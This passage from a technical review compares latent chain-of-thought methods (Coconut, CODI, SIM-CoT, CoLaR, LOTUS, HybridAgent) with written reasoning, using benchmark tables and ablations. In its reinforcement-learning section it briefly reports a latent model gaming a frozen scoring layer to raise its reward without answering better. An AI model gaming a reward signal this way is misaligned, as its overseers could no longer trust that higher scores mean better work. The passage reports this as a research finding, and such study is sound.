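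Removing the latent thoughts is less informative when accuracy falls. Without its thoughts, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K drops from 35.7% to 7.7%, but GPT-2 scores about 16.5% when trained to answer directly. The drop therefore overstates how much the thoughts contribute. Part of it probably comes from the unfamiliar input, since Coconut has learned to answer after six thoughts by the end of its curriculum.

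The altered-curriculum model scores 8 points higher on GSM8K without its latent thoughts, probably because it writes out a chain of thought instead, as Hao and colleagues' variant did when it had no latent thoughts. If so, the removal test compares latent steps with written steps in the same model, and the written steps work better.

### Changing the right answer on ProsQA

A model that doesn't need its latent steps on ProsQA might still search the graph while it reads the question. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* by editing the puzzles. For 405 of the 500 test puzzles, they found a single link whose change made the other category the right answer, and confirmed this with a graph-search program. A model that follows the path should change its answer on the edited puzzles.

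Among puzzles that each GPT-2 model had answered correctly before the edit, the written-CoT model switched to the new answer on 72.5%, Coconut on 16.6%, CODI on 3.8% and the no-CoT baseline on 0.3%. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original puzzles. As its curriculum went from two latent steps to three, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but its switching rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

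On 345 puzzles that allowed both kinds of edit, accuracy late in training was 96.8% after edits that kept the answer and 20.9% after edits that changed it. This gap suggests that the errors don't come mainly from any unusual features of the edited puzzles. The results fit the cluster shortcut described earlier, since changing one link leaves most of a cluster in place.

Having only two possible answers may encourage such shortcuts. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one open-ended and one with two answer choices. They replaced the latent vectors with noise at successive points in training. As training went on, the noise changed more answers on the open-ended version and fewer on the two-choice version. Coconut beat written CoT on the two-choice version but lost to it on the open-ended one. So on both tasks where Coconut beat written CoT, ProsQA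 and two-choice GSM8K, its answers had become less sensitive to its latent steps.

### Corrupting the steps

In their noise test, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent input just before the model answered or, for written CoT, to the last token before the answer. These are the Llama results, in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
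| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written CoT | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

The paper's text gives Coconut's original GSM8K score as around 34%, but that is the GPT-2 figure. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision of the latent steps reduces shortcuts. The GSM8K results on Llama fit this conclusion, since SIM-CoT and CoLaR lose most of their accuracy. On ProsQA, however, SIM-CoT's accuracy barely changes, even though it is strongly supervised there too.

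The latent methods are also compared with written CoT, whose accuracy on ProsQA falls to 0.4% when noise is added. But each ProsQA question has two choices, so a model that had only lost its reasoning would still be right about half the time. A score of 0.4% means that the noise stopped the model from producing a valid answer.

This is unsurprising given the size of the noise. Its standard deviation is 100 in each of the 2,048 coordinates, so its length is about 4,500 (100 × √2,048), while the average latent vector in the Llama models has a length of 44. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at a position, so noise a hundred times larger than the original vector would still dominate at the top layer, where the model chooses the next word.

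The noise also enters at different places in the two models. In Coconut, an end marker separates the last latent step from the answer, so the model starts its answer from a clean input. In the text model, the corrupted token comes immediately before the answer. The model can still attend to the rest of the written chain, which is intact, so lost reasoning is an even less likely cause of the collapse. The written-CoT row is therefore poor evidence about how much text models rely on what they write.

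Even for latent models, adding noise to the latent steps and removing them give different results. On GSM8K with GPT-2, CODI's accuracy falls from 43.6% to 8.9% when Cui and colleagues add noise, but only from 41.8% to 25.6% when Aswal and colleagues remove the steps. These are separate models, but their starting accuracies differ by less than two points. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA under noise, 89.0% in the main results and 97.8% in an appendix, though both are far above chance.

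Tests that disturb the latent steps less can also be inconclusive, because the result depends on what replaces the latent vectors. Jin and colleagues replaced all of CODI's latent vectors on ProsQA, using Llama. Average vectors changed 0.4% of answers and noise vectors of the same length as the originals changed 1.4%, but vectors of zeros changed 36.9%. Someone who tried only zeros would conclude that CODI uses its latent steps on ProsQA. But a vector of zeros is not a neutral input, because the model has never received one there.

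Replacing the model's reasoning with its reasoning from another problem is a better test, because the replacement is something the model could have produced and the same swap can be made with text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with written CoT but barely changed with Coconut, going from 60.9% to 61.0%. The swap still changed 17.9% of Coconut's answers, so the vectors had some influence, but that influence didn't make the answers more accurate.

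Swaps can also show that a model whose accuracy collapses without its latent vectors doesn't need vectors specific to the problem. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoT, a model that learns its latent vectors from images of written solutions. On 300 GSM8K problems, removing the vectors or replacing them with noise of the same length cut accuracy from 43% to 1%. But RoT scored 42% with another problem's vectors and 43% with one fixed set for every problem. It needs suitable vectors in those positions, but they don't have to come from the problem it is solving. CoLaR's collapse could have the same cause, which tests with zero latent steps or large noise can't rule out.

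### Retraining with controls

Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the recurrence instead of replacing it with pause tokens, and controlled for differences in training. They trained each model to answer in three ways: directly, after latent steps and after written steps. All three modes therefore shared the same weights and training data.

On ProsQA and ProntoQA, the scores for latent and direct answers differed by at most 0.4 points. With the Coconut version on GPT-2, both scored 6 points higher on ProsQA than written CoT. Since the model beat written CoT even when answering directly, beating it on this task is weak evidence for latent reasoning.

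On GSM8K, the latent mode gained little over direct answering.

| Model trained in all three modes | Latent minus direct, points | Latent minus written, points |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | −19.9 |

These figures may understate what latent steps can do. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate GPT-2 models, Coconut was 8.5 points behind written CoT instead of 19.2. Learning three modes at once seems to have hurt the latent mode more than the written one. If removing steps from a dedicated model overstates their value and joint training understates it, Coconut's true gain on arithmetic is somewhere in between.

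Changes to training can also make a model depend on its latent steps. Cui and colleagues kept examples from earlier stages in Coconut's later training, and in the early stages trained the model to predict only the next step. With both changes, noise reduced ProsQA accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. Neither change alone had much effect. Without noise, the model was about 4 points less accurate than ordinary Coconut, so the added dependence did not improve its performance. Since 4.4% is far below chance, the noise must again have broken the output.

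Keeping the earlier examples did help on arithmetic, raising GPT-2 Coconut's score from 34.1% to 41.1%. Written CoT scored 43.6% in the same experiments, so the better schedule closed most of the gap.

### Several candidates in one vector

Hao and colleagues proposed that one thought can hold several possible next steps, an idea researchers call superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three kinds of model. They first ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B and sometimes replaced a mixture of words with its single most likely word. The hidden states with and without the replacement were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. The replacement removed little information because the average mixture had an entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 1.2 equally likely words.

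Decoding the thoughts of fine-tuned Coconut models on ProsQA showed that the final answer was dominant from the start, before any latent step, and remained so. In the written-CoT model, the next concept on the path was dominant early, and the answer became dominant only at the end.

Superposition did appear in small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. They gave most weight to the correct next concept and some to its neighbors. Removing the latent thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, but some of that drop comes from the training, which taught the model to name the first concept on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With fewer thoughts, it has learned to give an earlier concept, which is the wrong answer. The need for the thoughts also varied with the model's shape, since removing them from a narrower 12-layer version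 with about as many parameters lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

Cui and colleagues found more variety on arithmetic. They ran their retrained GPT-2 Coconut for some latent steps, then sampled the rest of the solution as text 100 times. After one latent step, the samples contained 18.8 different next steps on average, compared with 3.7 after one written step. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 82% of problems, compared with 62% for text. But a majority vote was no more accurate than with text (44.2% against 44.1%), and after five latent steps it was less accurate (39.4% against 43.6%). The number of different final answers also fell as latent steps were added, which would not happen in a widening breadth-first search. The extra variety may just reflect uncertainty about the right step.

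### Intermediate results in CODI's vectors

The best evidence that latent steps can do useful computation comes from CODI on arithmetic. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B and gave it three-step problems built from 20 templates. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. When they decoded the latent vectors into words, the first intermediate value appeared in the third vector and the second in the fifth.

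Being able to decode intermediate values from latent steps is weak evidence that those steps produce the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded a correct solution from the latent vectors in 65% to 93% of correctly answered GSM8K problems when they allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps, but they call this evidence correlational. Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate values more often from their pause-token control than from CODI, even though the control has no recurrence and is much less accurate.

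Cywinski and colleagues replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate value as the original, but fell noticeably when they had a different one. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions. Putting a different second intermediate value into the fifth vector made the model give the corresponding new answer much more often than a random vector did, though still in a minority of cases. These results are much harder to explain by general disruption than a collapse under noise is.

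They also tested whether the latent vectors alone were enough. They averaged away the specific numbers in the question, after which the model was almost never correct, and then restored the latent vectors. Accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well. The model therefore gets some of its answers from the values in its latent vectors, but it usually needs the question too. It can also work out part of the solution while reading the question.

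To measure how much the latent steps help, Cywinski and colleagues also trained one model to answer directly, with latent steps or with written steps. On GSM8K it scored 36.7%, 41.6% and 42.1% respectively. The gain over answering directly was larger on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, where the scores were 67.8%, 83.3% and 80.4%. Latent steps did about as well as written ones, but the model's written mode was weak for this backbone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's separate written-CoT model, trained on GSM8K-Aug, scored 59.4% on GSM8K.

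## CODI and its successors: from GPT-2 to 8-billion-parameter models

CODI's latent steps contribute somewhat to solving arithmetic problems, so CODI and its successors test whether latent reasoning can match text better than Coconut does. They match written CoT on GSM8K with GPT-2, but most trail it by 2 to 9 points with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The written CoT in these comparisons is also short and learned by imitation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gains 10 points on GSM8K when reinforcement learning lets it develop longer reasoning of its own.

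### One model as teacher and student

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's low arithmetic scores to its curriculum, because anything the model fails to learn at one stage carries over into the next. CODI drops the curriculum and trains a single model on two tasks for every problem. As the teacher, the model learns to write the solution steps and the answer to a question. As the student, it learns to answer the same question after producing six continuous thoughts.

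Both tasks end with the words "The answer is:". At the colon, the teacher's hidden states can draw on the whole written solution, and training pushes the student's hidden states at the same colon towards them. The total loss is

*L* = α *L*(teacher) + β *L*(student) + γ *L*(distillation).

The first two terms are ordinary next-token losses. The third is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon, over all layers. Its gradient passes only through the student's computation. Shen and colleagues set α and β to 1, and γ to 1 for GPT-2 and 20 for Llama.

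Most of CODI's gain depends on the distillation term. GPT-2 scores 19.1% on GSM8K with direct answering and 43.7% with CODI, but only 24.5% with CODI minus that term. The teacher's solutions also leave out the last written step, because it contains the answer, which the teacher could copy to the colon without encoding any reasoning there. Keeping that step lowered the student's score to 31.7%.

Shen and colleagues also compared CODI with a text model trained to be terse, a control that most of this literature lacks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write only intermediate results, such as "20, 7, 27", before the answer, and it scored 34.0%. Adding the operators raised this to 35.7%. These chains are roughly as short as CODI's latent ones, so at that length latent reasoning scored 8 to 10 points higher than text.

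### SIM-CoT and CoLaR

CODI gives the latent steps a target only at the end. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that such loose supervision fails when the number of steps grows. When they trained Coconut on GPT-2 with five latent steps instead of four, some runs collapsed, with accuracy as low as 12.5%. In a failed run, the latent vectors had become almost identical and no longer encoded the arithmetic operators.

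SIM-CoT adds a second language model during training. This decoder must write out each step of the solution from the corresponding latent vector, so each vector has to contain its own step. Training takes more compute because the decoder is a copy of the backbone, but the decoder is not used at inference. Wei and colleagues added it to both Coconut and CODI.

*Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoLaR, which builds its targets directly from the written solution. It adds up the embeddings of *c* consecutive tokens and divides the sum by √*c*. If the embeddings are uncorrelated with variance σ², this scaling keeps the variance at σ², whereas a plain average would reduce it to σ²/*c*. A small extra network then learns to predict the next compressed vector. Since the targets are known in advance, CoLaR can train on all positions in parallel, which Coconut and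 CODI can't. The model also determines when to stop, and a user can set *c* in the prompt.

CoLaR's network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each latent vector, then samples the vector from the resulting distribution. It can therefore produce several latent chains for the same question, which is necessary for reinforcement learning, whereas CODI and Coconut always produce the same one.

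### The advantage reverses as models grow

Two later methods extend the comparison. *KaVa* (2025) trains the latent steps to match a compressed version of the teacher's KV cache. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduces LOTUS, which combines latent positions with looping.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent after training on GSM8K-Aug. Each row uses the baselines published with that latent method.

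| Backbone | Latent method | No-CoT | Written CoT | Latent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | CODI | 19.1 | 44.1 | 43.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut + SIM-CoT | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.8 | +2.1 |
| GPT-2 | CODI + SIM-CoT | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | LOTUS | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | KaVa | 31.5 | 50.6 | 46.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 30.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 | −6.0 |
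| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI + SIM-CoT | 28.8 | 58.4 | 56.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoLaR, *c* = 2 | – | 49.4 | 40.1 | −9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | KaVa | 30.9 | 61.6 | 56.5 | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LOTUS | 28.8 | 58.4 | 57.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CODI + SIM-CoT | 38.3 | 71.5 | 62.3 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KaVa | 41.7 | 73.2 | 65.7 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LOTUS | 38.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI + SIM-CoT | 39.5 | 71.7 | 64.1 | −7.6 |

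On GPT-2, SIM-CoT can fairly be described as level with written CoT. Its abstract highlights a 2.1-point win, but that is a difference of 28 problems out of 1,319, or about 1.1 standard errors by the formula used for Coconut on Llama. The lead would shrink to 0.7 points against the written-CoT score that Shen and colleagues got from GPT-2.

The abstract also describes SIM-CoT as "closing the performance gap" on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. SIM-CoT narrows the gap with written CoT on that model from 10.6 points for plain CODI to 7.6, which is still more than four standard errors. The win on GPT-2 also comes from adding SIM-CoT to Coconut, while the 8B result comes from adding it to CODI. With CODI plus SIM-CoT at every model size, the differences from written CoT are −0.1, −2.3, −9.2 and −7.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

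Latent steps help larger models about as much as smaller ones: CODI plus SIM-CoT beats direct answering by 24 to 27 points at every size. But the gain from written CoT rises from 24 points on GPT-2 to 33 and 32 on the two largest models, where it outperforms the latent method.

This trend may partly reflect a difference in set-up. Judging by the reported token counts, Wei and colleagues used twelve latent positions on the two smaller models but only six on the two larger ones. This probably isn't the main cause, because CODI's accuracy on GPT-2 peaked at six thoughts and KaVa's gap also widens with model size.

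On three other arithmetic sets that neither model trained on, the 8B latent model averages 65.2% and the text model 62.6%. Most of this lead comes from SVAMP (79.4% against 73.1%), where the problems need the least reasoning, about 1.2 steps on average. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the GSM8K questions, the two are almost equal (16.3% and 16.5%).

CoLaR's reported advantage over earlier latent methods should also be treated with caution. Tan and colleagues had no released code for CODI, so they wrote their own version, which scored 13.3% on GSM8K. Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI with the same backbone and dataset. They trained it for about 48 hours on one A100, whereas Tan and colleagues stopped every method after 50 epochs or 12 hours. CoLaR's claimed 4.8-point loss relative to written CoT is an average over four datasets, and the loss on GSM8K alone is 9.3 points.

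### LOTUS comes close by using more computation

LOTUS is the exception to the trend. It places 150 latent positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over them six times. Training then requires each position to predict a particular token of the written solution through the model's usual output head. When the 3B Llama processes one problem at a time, the latent phase takes 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for writing the equations.

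The text model, however, writes only about 28 tokens. LOTUS runs 150 positions through the model six times, or 900 token passes, so by the 2N rule it uses roughly 32 times the FLOPs on reasoning. It also keeps about five times as many positions in the KV cache. LOTUS is faster for a single user because it needs six sequential passes instead of 28, but a company running its chips near capacity would pay much more for the same answer.

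The gap at 3B also depends on the baseline. Fan and colleagues took the written-CoT scores from SIM-CoT and compared them with their own three-run averages for LOTUS. LOTUS is 1.5 points behind that baseline, but would be 3.2 points behind *KaVa*'s written-CoT score for a 3B Llama. For solutions written in full sentences, Fan and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and LOTUS scored 68.1% and written CoT 68.4%.

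LOTUS seems to need its depth. Separately trained models scored 52.6% with four loops, 68.1% with five and 70.0% with six. A six-loop model trained without the token targets scored 63.3%. Since 71% of the solution's tokens are the top prediction at their positions, LOTUS is close to writing out all the equations at once. That makes it easier to monitor than Coconut. However, it needs roughly one position for every token it replaces, and the number of positions is fixed in advance, so it could not be applied unchanged to a chain of 12,000 tokens.

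### What the text baseline was allowed to write

The written-CoT models in the table learned from GSM8K-Aug's bare equations and write only 25 to 28 tokens per problem, too few to restate the question, check a result or try again.

The equation format does not seem to explain the text baseline's weak performance, because the baseline does worse when fine-tuned on GSM8K-Aug-NL, a companion dataset that keeps the explanations around the equations.

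| Written CoT on GSM8K | Trained on equations | Trained on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 68.4 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra words, which make the solutions harder to imitate. Even these solutions average only 60 to 70 tokens. In both formats, the text model copies short solutions that GPT-4 wrote and never learns which reasoning works best for itself.

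This training appears to hold the larger models back. In SIM-CoT's results with written CoT, the 8B model scores 71.7%, only 0.2 points more than the 3B model. Tan and colleagues got 76.5% from an 8B Llama that wrote about 94 tokens per problem. The baseline also depends on who trained it. On Llama-3.2-1B with the same equations, written CoT scores 49.4%, 58.4% or 61.6%, a 12-point spread that is wider than any gap in the table above.

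The clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned it on equation-style solutions and got 60.5% on GSM8K. Özeren and Assenmacher fine-tuned it on solutions written in sentences and got 62.6%, as reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025). After they applied reinforcement learning with 10,000 maths problems, the score rose to 72.6% and the average answer grew from 105 tokens to 216.

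Fine-tuning can even make the text baseline less accurate than the original model. On MATH-500, a harder set of 500 competition-style problems, the Qwen base model scored 25.4% with one worked example in its prompt, but 22.0% after fine-tuning on grade-school solutions. If a latent method matched a baseline weakened by fine-tuning, that would show that latent steps can reproduce short solutions in fewer passes, but not that they can replace the released model's reasoning.

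An experiment by Tan and colleagues probably has this problem. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on short solutions from the MATH dataset, although DeepSeek had trained that model on long reasoning from R1. The resulting text baseline used 209 tokens per problem and scored 23.5%. Özeren and Assenmacher's ordinary Qwen model, of similar size, reached 38.7% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning. The test sets and backbones differ, but a model trained for long reasoning should not be this far behind.

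### Reinforcement learning for latent thinking

Latent models might also improve if they could learn from their own successes. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model samples several answers to a question and training favors those that beat the group's average. With reward *r* for one answer, the weight on it is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

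If one answer in four is right, it gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6.

GRPO works by changing token probabilities, which continuous thoughts don't have. Özeren and Assenmacher trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Coconut's curriculum and six latent steps, then applied GRPO to the remaining text only. They also designed an alternative called Latent RL, which trains a small scoring layer to predict from each latent step whether the answer will be right, then adjusts the model to raise the predicted score. The table gives results in per cent.

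| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, any of 4 right | MATH-500, one answer | MATH-500, any of 4 right | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one worked example | 73.4 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 589 |
| Text, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 290 |
| Text, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 82.5 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 366 |
| Latent, Coconut-style | 29.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 19 |
| Latent, then GRPO | 24.1 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 18 |
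| Latent, then Latent RL | 30.1 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 19 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) added 16.7 points to the text model's score on MATH-500 and less than one point to the latent model's. Latent RL was unstable, and when Özeren and Assenmacher froze the scoring layer to stabilize training, the model learned to get higher scores from that layer without answering better. Running the Coconut-style model with up to 64 latent steps didn't help either, and accuracy fell sharply at 64.

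However, the latent model was weak before reinforcement learning. In their ablations, the Coconut-style model scored 17.9% on GSM8K with one answer per question, little more than half the score Amos and colleagues got from Coconut on the same backbone. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to build on, so a stronger latent model might have gained more.

CoLaR did improve with GRPO, perhaps because its sampled vectors have probabilities that GRPO can adjust. On MATH, the version built on the R1-distilled model rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, while its chains shrank from 57 latent steps to 10. Tan and colleagues shortened the chains by averaging the reward over the steps of each chain, which favors short correct chains. Without the averaging, the chains grew to the limit of 128 steps and accuracy was 13.8%. Nearly thirteen times as many latent steps did not improve accuracy, so the model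 wasn't using them the way text models use longer reasoning.

CoLaR's best results come from the 8B Llama.

| 8B Llama | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 76.5 | 54.6 | 35.7 |
| CoLaR | 70.8 | 45.8 | 32.4 |
| CoLaR with reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 52.4 | 37.5 |

On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, CoLaR beats its text teacher, using 67 latent steps where the teacher uses 216 tokens. On MATH-500 it comes within 2.2 points of the teacher, using 18 steps to the teacher's 168 tokens. These are the strongest latent results in this group on harder questions. But only the latent model was trained with reinforcement learning, and Özeren and Assenmacher's results suggest how much the text model could have gained from it. Tan and colleagues also give no score for an 8B model trained to answer directly, so it is unclear how much of the 52.4% depends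 on the latent steps.

### Sampling many latent answers

Text models can also improve by writing several solutions and choosing among them. Coconut and CODI give the same answer every time, so You, Li and colleagues (2025) had to add randomness in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*. They either switched off random parts of the network at each latent step or added Gaussian noise to the latent vectors. They also trained a reward model that scores latent steps to choose among the results. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) also combines sampling with a latent reward model.

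You and colleagues relied on checkpoints that other groups released, so their main experiments use Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and CoLaR on the 1B Llama. Their comparison with text uses GPT-2. The figures are GSM8K accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the number of decoding steps relative to direct answering.

| GPT-2 | Accuracy | Decoding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, one answer | 34.0 | 6 |
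| Coconut, reward model picks one of 4 | 34.5 | 24 |
| Coconut, any of 4 right | 46.7 | 24 |
| Written CoT, one answer | 42.9 | 30 |
| Written CoT, any of 4 right | 50.7 | 120 |

You et al. conclude that Coconut with sampling outperforms written CoT in fewer steps, by 46.7% to 42.9%. But the 46.7% counts a problem as solved if any of four answers is right, and a user would not know which one. When the reward model picks the answer, Coconut is right 34.5% of the time, half a point more than without sampling. Written CoT is therefore 8.4 points more accurate, using 30 steps to Coconut's 24.

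Drawing 32 latent answers from Coconut and choosing one takes 1.7 seconds on an H100 chip, compared with 9.8 seconds for 32 written chains. But a single written chain takes only 0.4 seconds and is more accurate than selected latent answers, which reach at most 35.4% in the paper's ablations.

Sampling helps little on the paper's largest backbones, which are 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the image-trained method RoT. With 16 samples, the share of problems that the 4B version solves at least once rises only from 37.5% to 39.7% on GSM8K and from 20.3% to 22.0% on MATH-500. In the earlier swap tests, RoT did about as well with another problem's vectors as with the right ones. If the vectors carry so little information about the problem, disturbing them would produce few new answers.

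## Latent methods on modern reasoning models and agents

The text baselines for CODI and its successors mostly wrote about 25 tokens of equations per problem. Researchers have since tried latent methods on newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which write hundreds or thousands of tokens when reasoning in text and may call tools. In the most careful of these comparisons, a system that alternates between written and latent reasoning roughly matches text reasoning on mathematics and beats it on web search. But its latent steps are close to ordinary words, and its savings on mathematics are much smaller than the headline figures.

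### Soft Thinking

Soft Thinking is the easiest method to try on an existing reasoning model because it needs no training. Its next input is the probability-weighted mixture of word embeddings described earlier. When one word has nearly all the probability, this mixture is almost the same as that word's embedding. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this was usually the case in QwQ-32B, so a large effect from Soft Thinking would be surprising.

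*TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) retested Soft Thinking on three small models, using the same prompts and decoding settings as for written CoT. The table gives average percentage accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems.

| Backbone | Written CoT | Soft Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 38.2 | 37.1 | −1.0 |
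| SmolLM3-3B | 41.5 | 47.0 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.6 | 56.1 | −0.4 |

Four fifths of the gain on SmolLM3 comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rises from 58.9% to 76.7%. On the other three benchmarks the gain is at most 2 points.

Part of that rise may have little to do with reasoning. Lin and colleagues stopped every answer at 2,048 tokens and marked it wrong if the final result was not in a box. Under these rules, Qwen3-4B with written CoT scored 16.2% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its answers must have been unfinished or unboxed, so a method could gain a lot just by making the model finish in the right format.

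### How HybridAgent switches modes

The fullest comparison with trained text models comes from Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*. Their system, HybridAgent, writes text like an ordinary model and can call a search engine or run Python code. When it generates a special entry marker, it switches to latent mode. A small network called HybridLink then turns each final hidden state *h* into the next input:

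*R(h)* = *h* + *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*h*).

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. The network corrects for the mismatch between hidden states and word embeddings. A 14-billion-parameter version that fed back *h* unchanged, as Coconut does, scored 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 88.2% for the full design.

After each latent step, the software finds the token whose embedding is closest in direction to *R(h)*. If that token is the exit marker, the model returns to text. A latent passage lasts 16 to 256 steps. The KV cache keeps the latent steps, so the model can still attend to them after a tool returns its result.

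The first training stage, HybridSFT, is supervised fine-tuning on 54,000 written solutions that include tool calls. Other language models help choose which passages to make latent, as does the backbone's own uncertainty about each passage. Routine passages that the backbone finds predictable become latent, while tool calls and key decisions stay in text. Training then has three steps:

1. The backbone learns where to place the markers.
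2. With the backbone frozen, HybridLink learns to output the embedding of the next word in each latent passage.
3. Both train on HybridLink's own outputs in place of the true embeddings, because those are the inputs the model will get at inference.

The third step raised the 14B model's MATH-500 score from 73.8% to 84.2%.

The second stage, HybridRL, uses GRPO. Latent steps have no token probabilities, but HybridLink is frozen at this stage and always gives the same output for the same hidden state. The only random choices are therefore the written tokens, and GRPO adjusts only their probabilities. Each update replays the latent vectors recorded during the model's attempt. The reward covers correct answers and valid formatting, with a bonus of 0.1 for using both tools. It does not directly favor latent steps, but the 14B model used more of them as training went on.

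### Accuracy against text models with the same training data

CoLaR's best results compare a latent model trained with reinforcement learning to a text model trained without it. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem. Their text agents start from the same Qwen3 base models as their latent agents, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and are fine-tuned on the same data. The text agents then train on the same reinforcement-learning problems, using either GRPO or ARPO, a variant designed for tool use.

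The table gives the 14B results in per cent. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and MuSiQue requires combining facts from several passages.

| 14B model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 31.7 | 83.8 | 43.9 | 78.0 | 28.0 |
| HybridAgent, fine-tuned | 32.5 | 31.7 | 84.2 | 45.5 | 78.7 | 29.5 |
| Text with GRPO | 40.8 | 42.5 | 87.4 | 52.5 | 81.0 | 32.0 |
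| Text with ARPO | 42.1 | 43.3 | 87.0 | 54.0 | 80.3 | 31.5 |
| HybridAgent with HybridRL | 43.3 | 45.8 | 88.2 | 55.1 | 81.7 | 34.5 |

After reinforcement learning, HybridAgent beats the better text agent on all six benchmarks at both 8B and 14B, but most of the leads are small. On maths they range from 0.8 to 2.5 points, while the 95% confidence intervals for HybridAgent's scores, computed from five seeds, average ±3.8 points. No single maths result is convincing, but a lead in every comparison is some evidence of a real advantage.

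The leads are larger on tasks that depend on searching the web. At 8B, HybridAgent scores 42.5% on WebWalker, which requires finding information across a website's pages, and the better text agent scores 32.0%. On Seal-Hard, a broad set of difficult questions from SealQA, where search results can be misleading, the scores are 35.8% and 26.0%. Both gaps are too large to be noise, since the average interval on these tasks is only ±1.7 points.

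On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the 8B HybridAgent scored 43.7%, compared with 38.8% for the text agent. HybridAgent also scored 38.8% when trained without the tool bonus, so the bonus could explain the whole lead if the text agents trained without it. On WebWalker, removing the bonus lowered HybridAgent's score by only 1.5 points.

HybridAgent-14B also beat several much larger models on GAIA. It scored 52.4%, while Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna, two of those models, scored 41.7% and 37.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it scored 16.0%, compared with 31.4% for Kimi-K3. Zou and colleagues gave the agent frameworks they compared the same tools as HybridAgent, but they don't mention giving the larger models any. Those models scored only 4% to 17% on WebWalker, as one might expect if they had no search engine.

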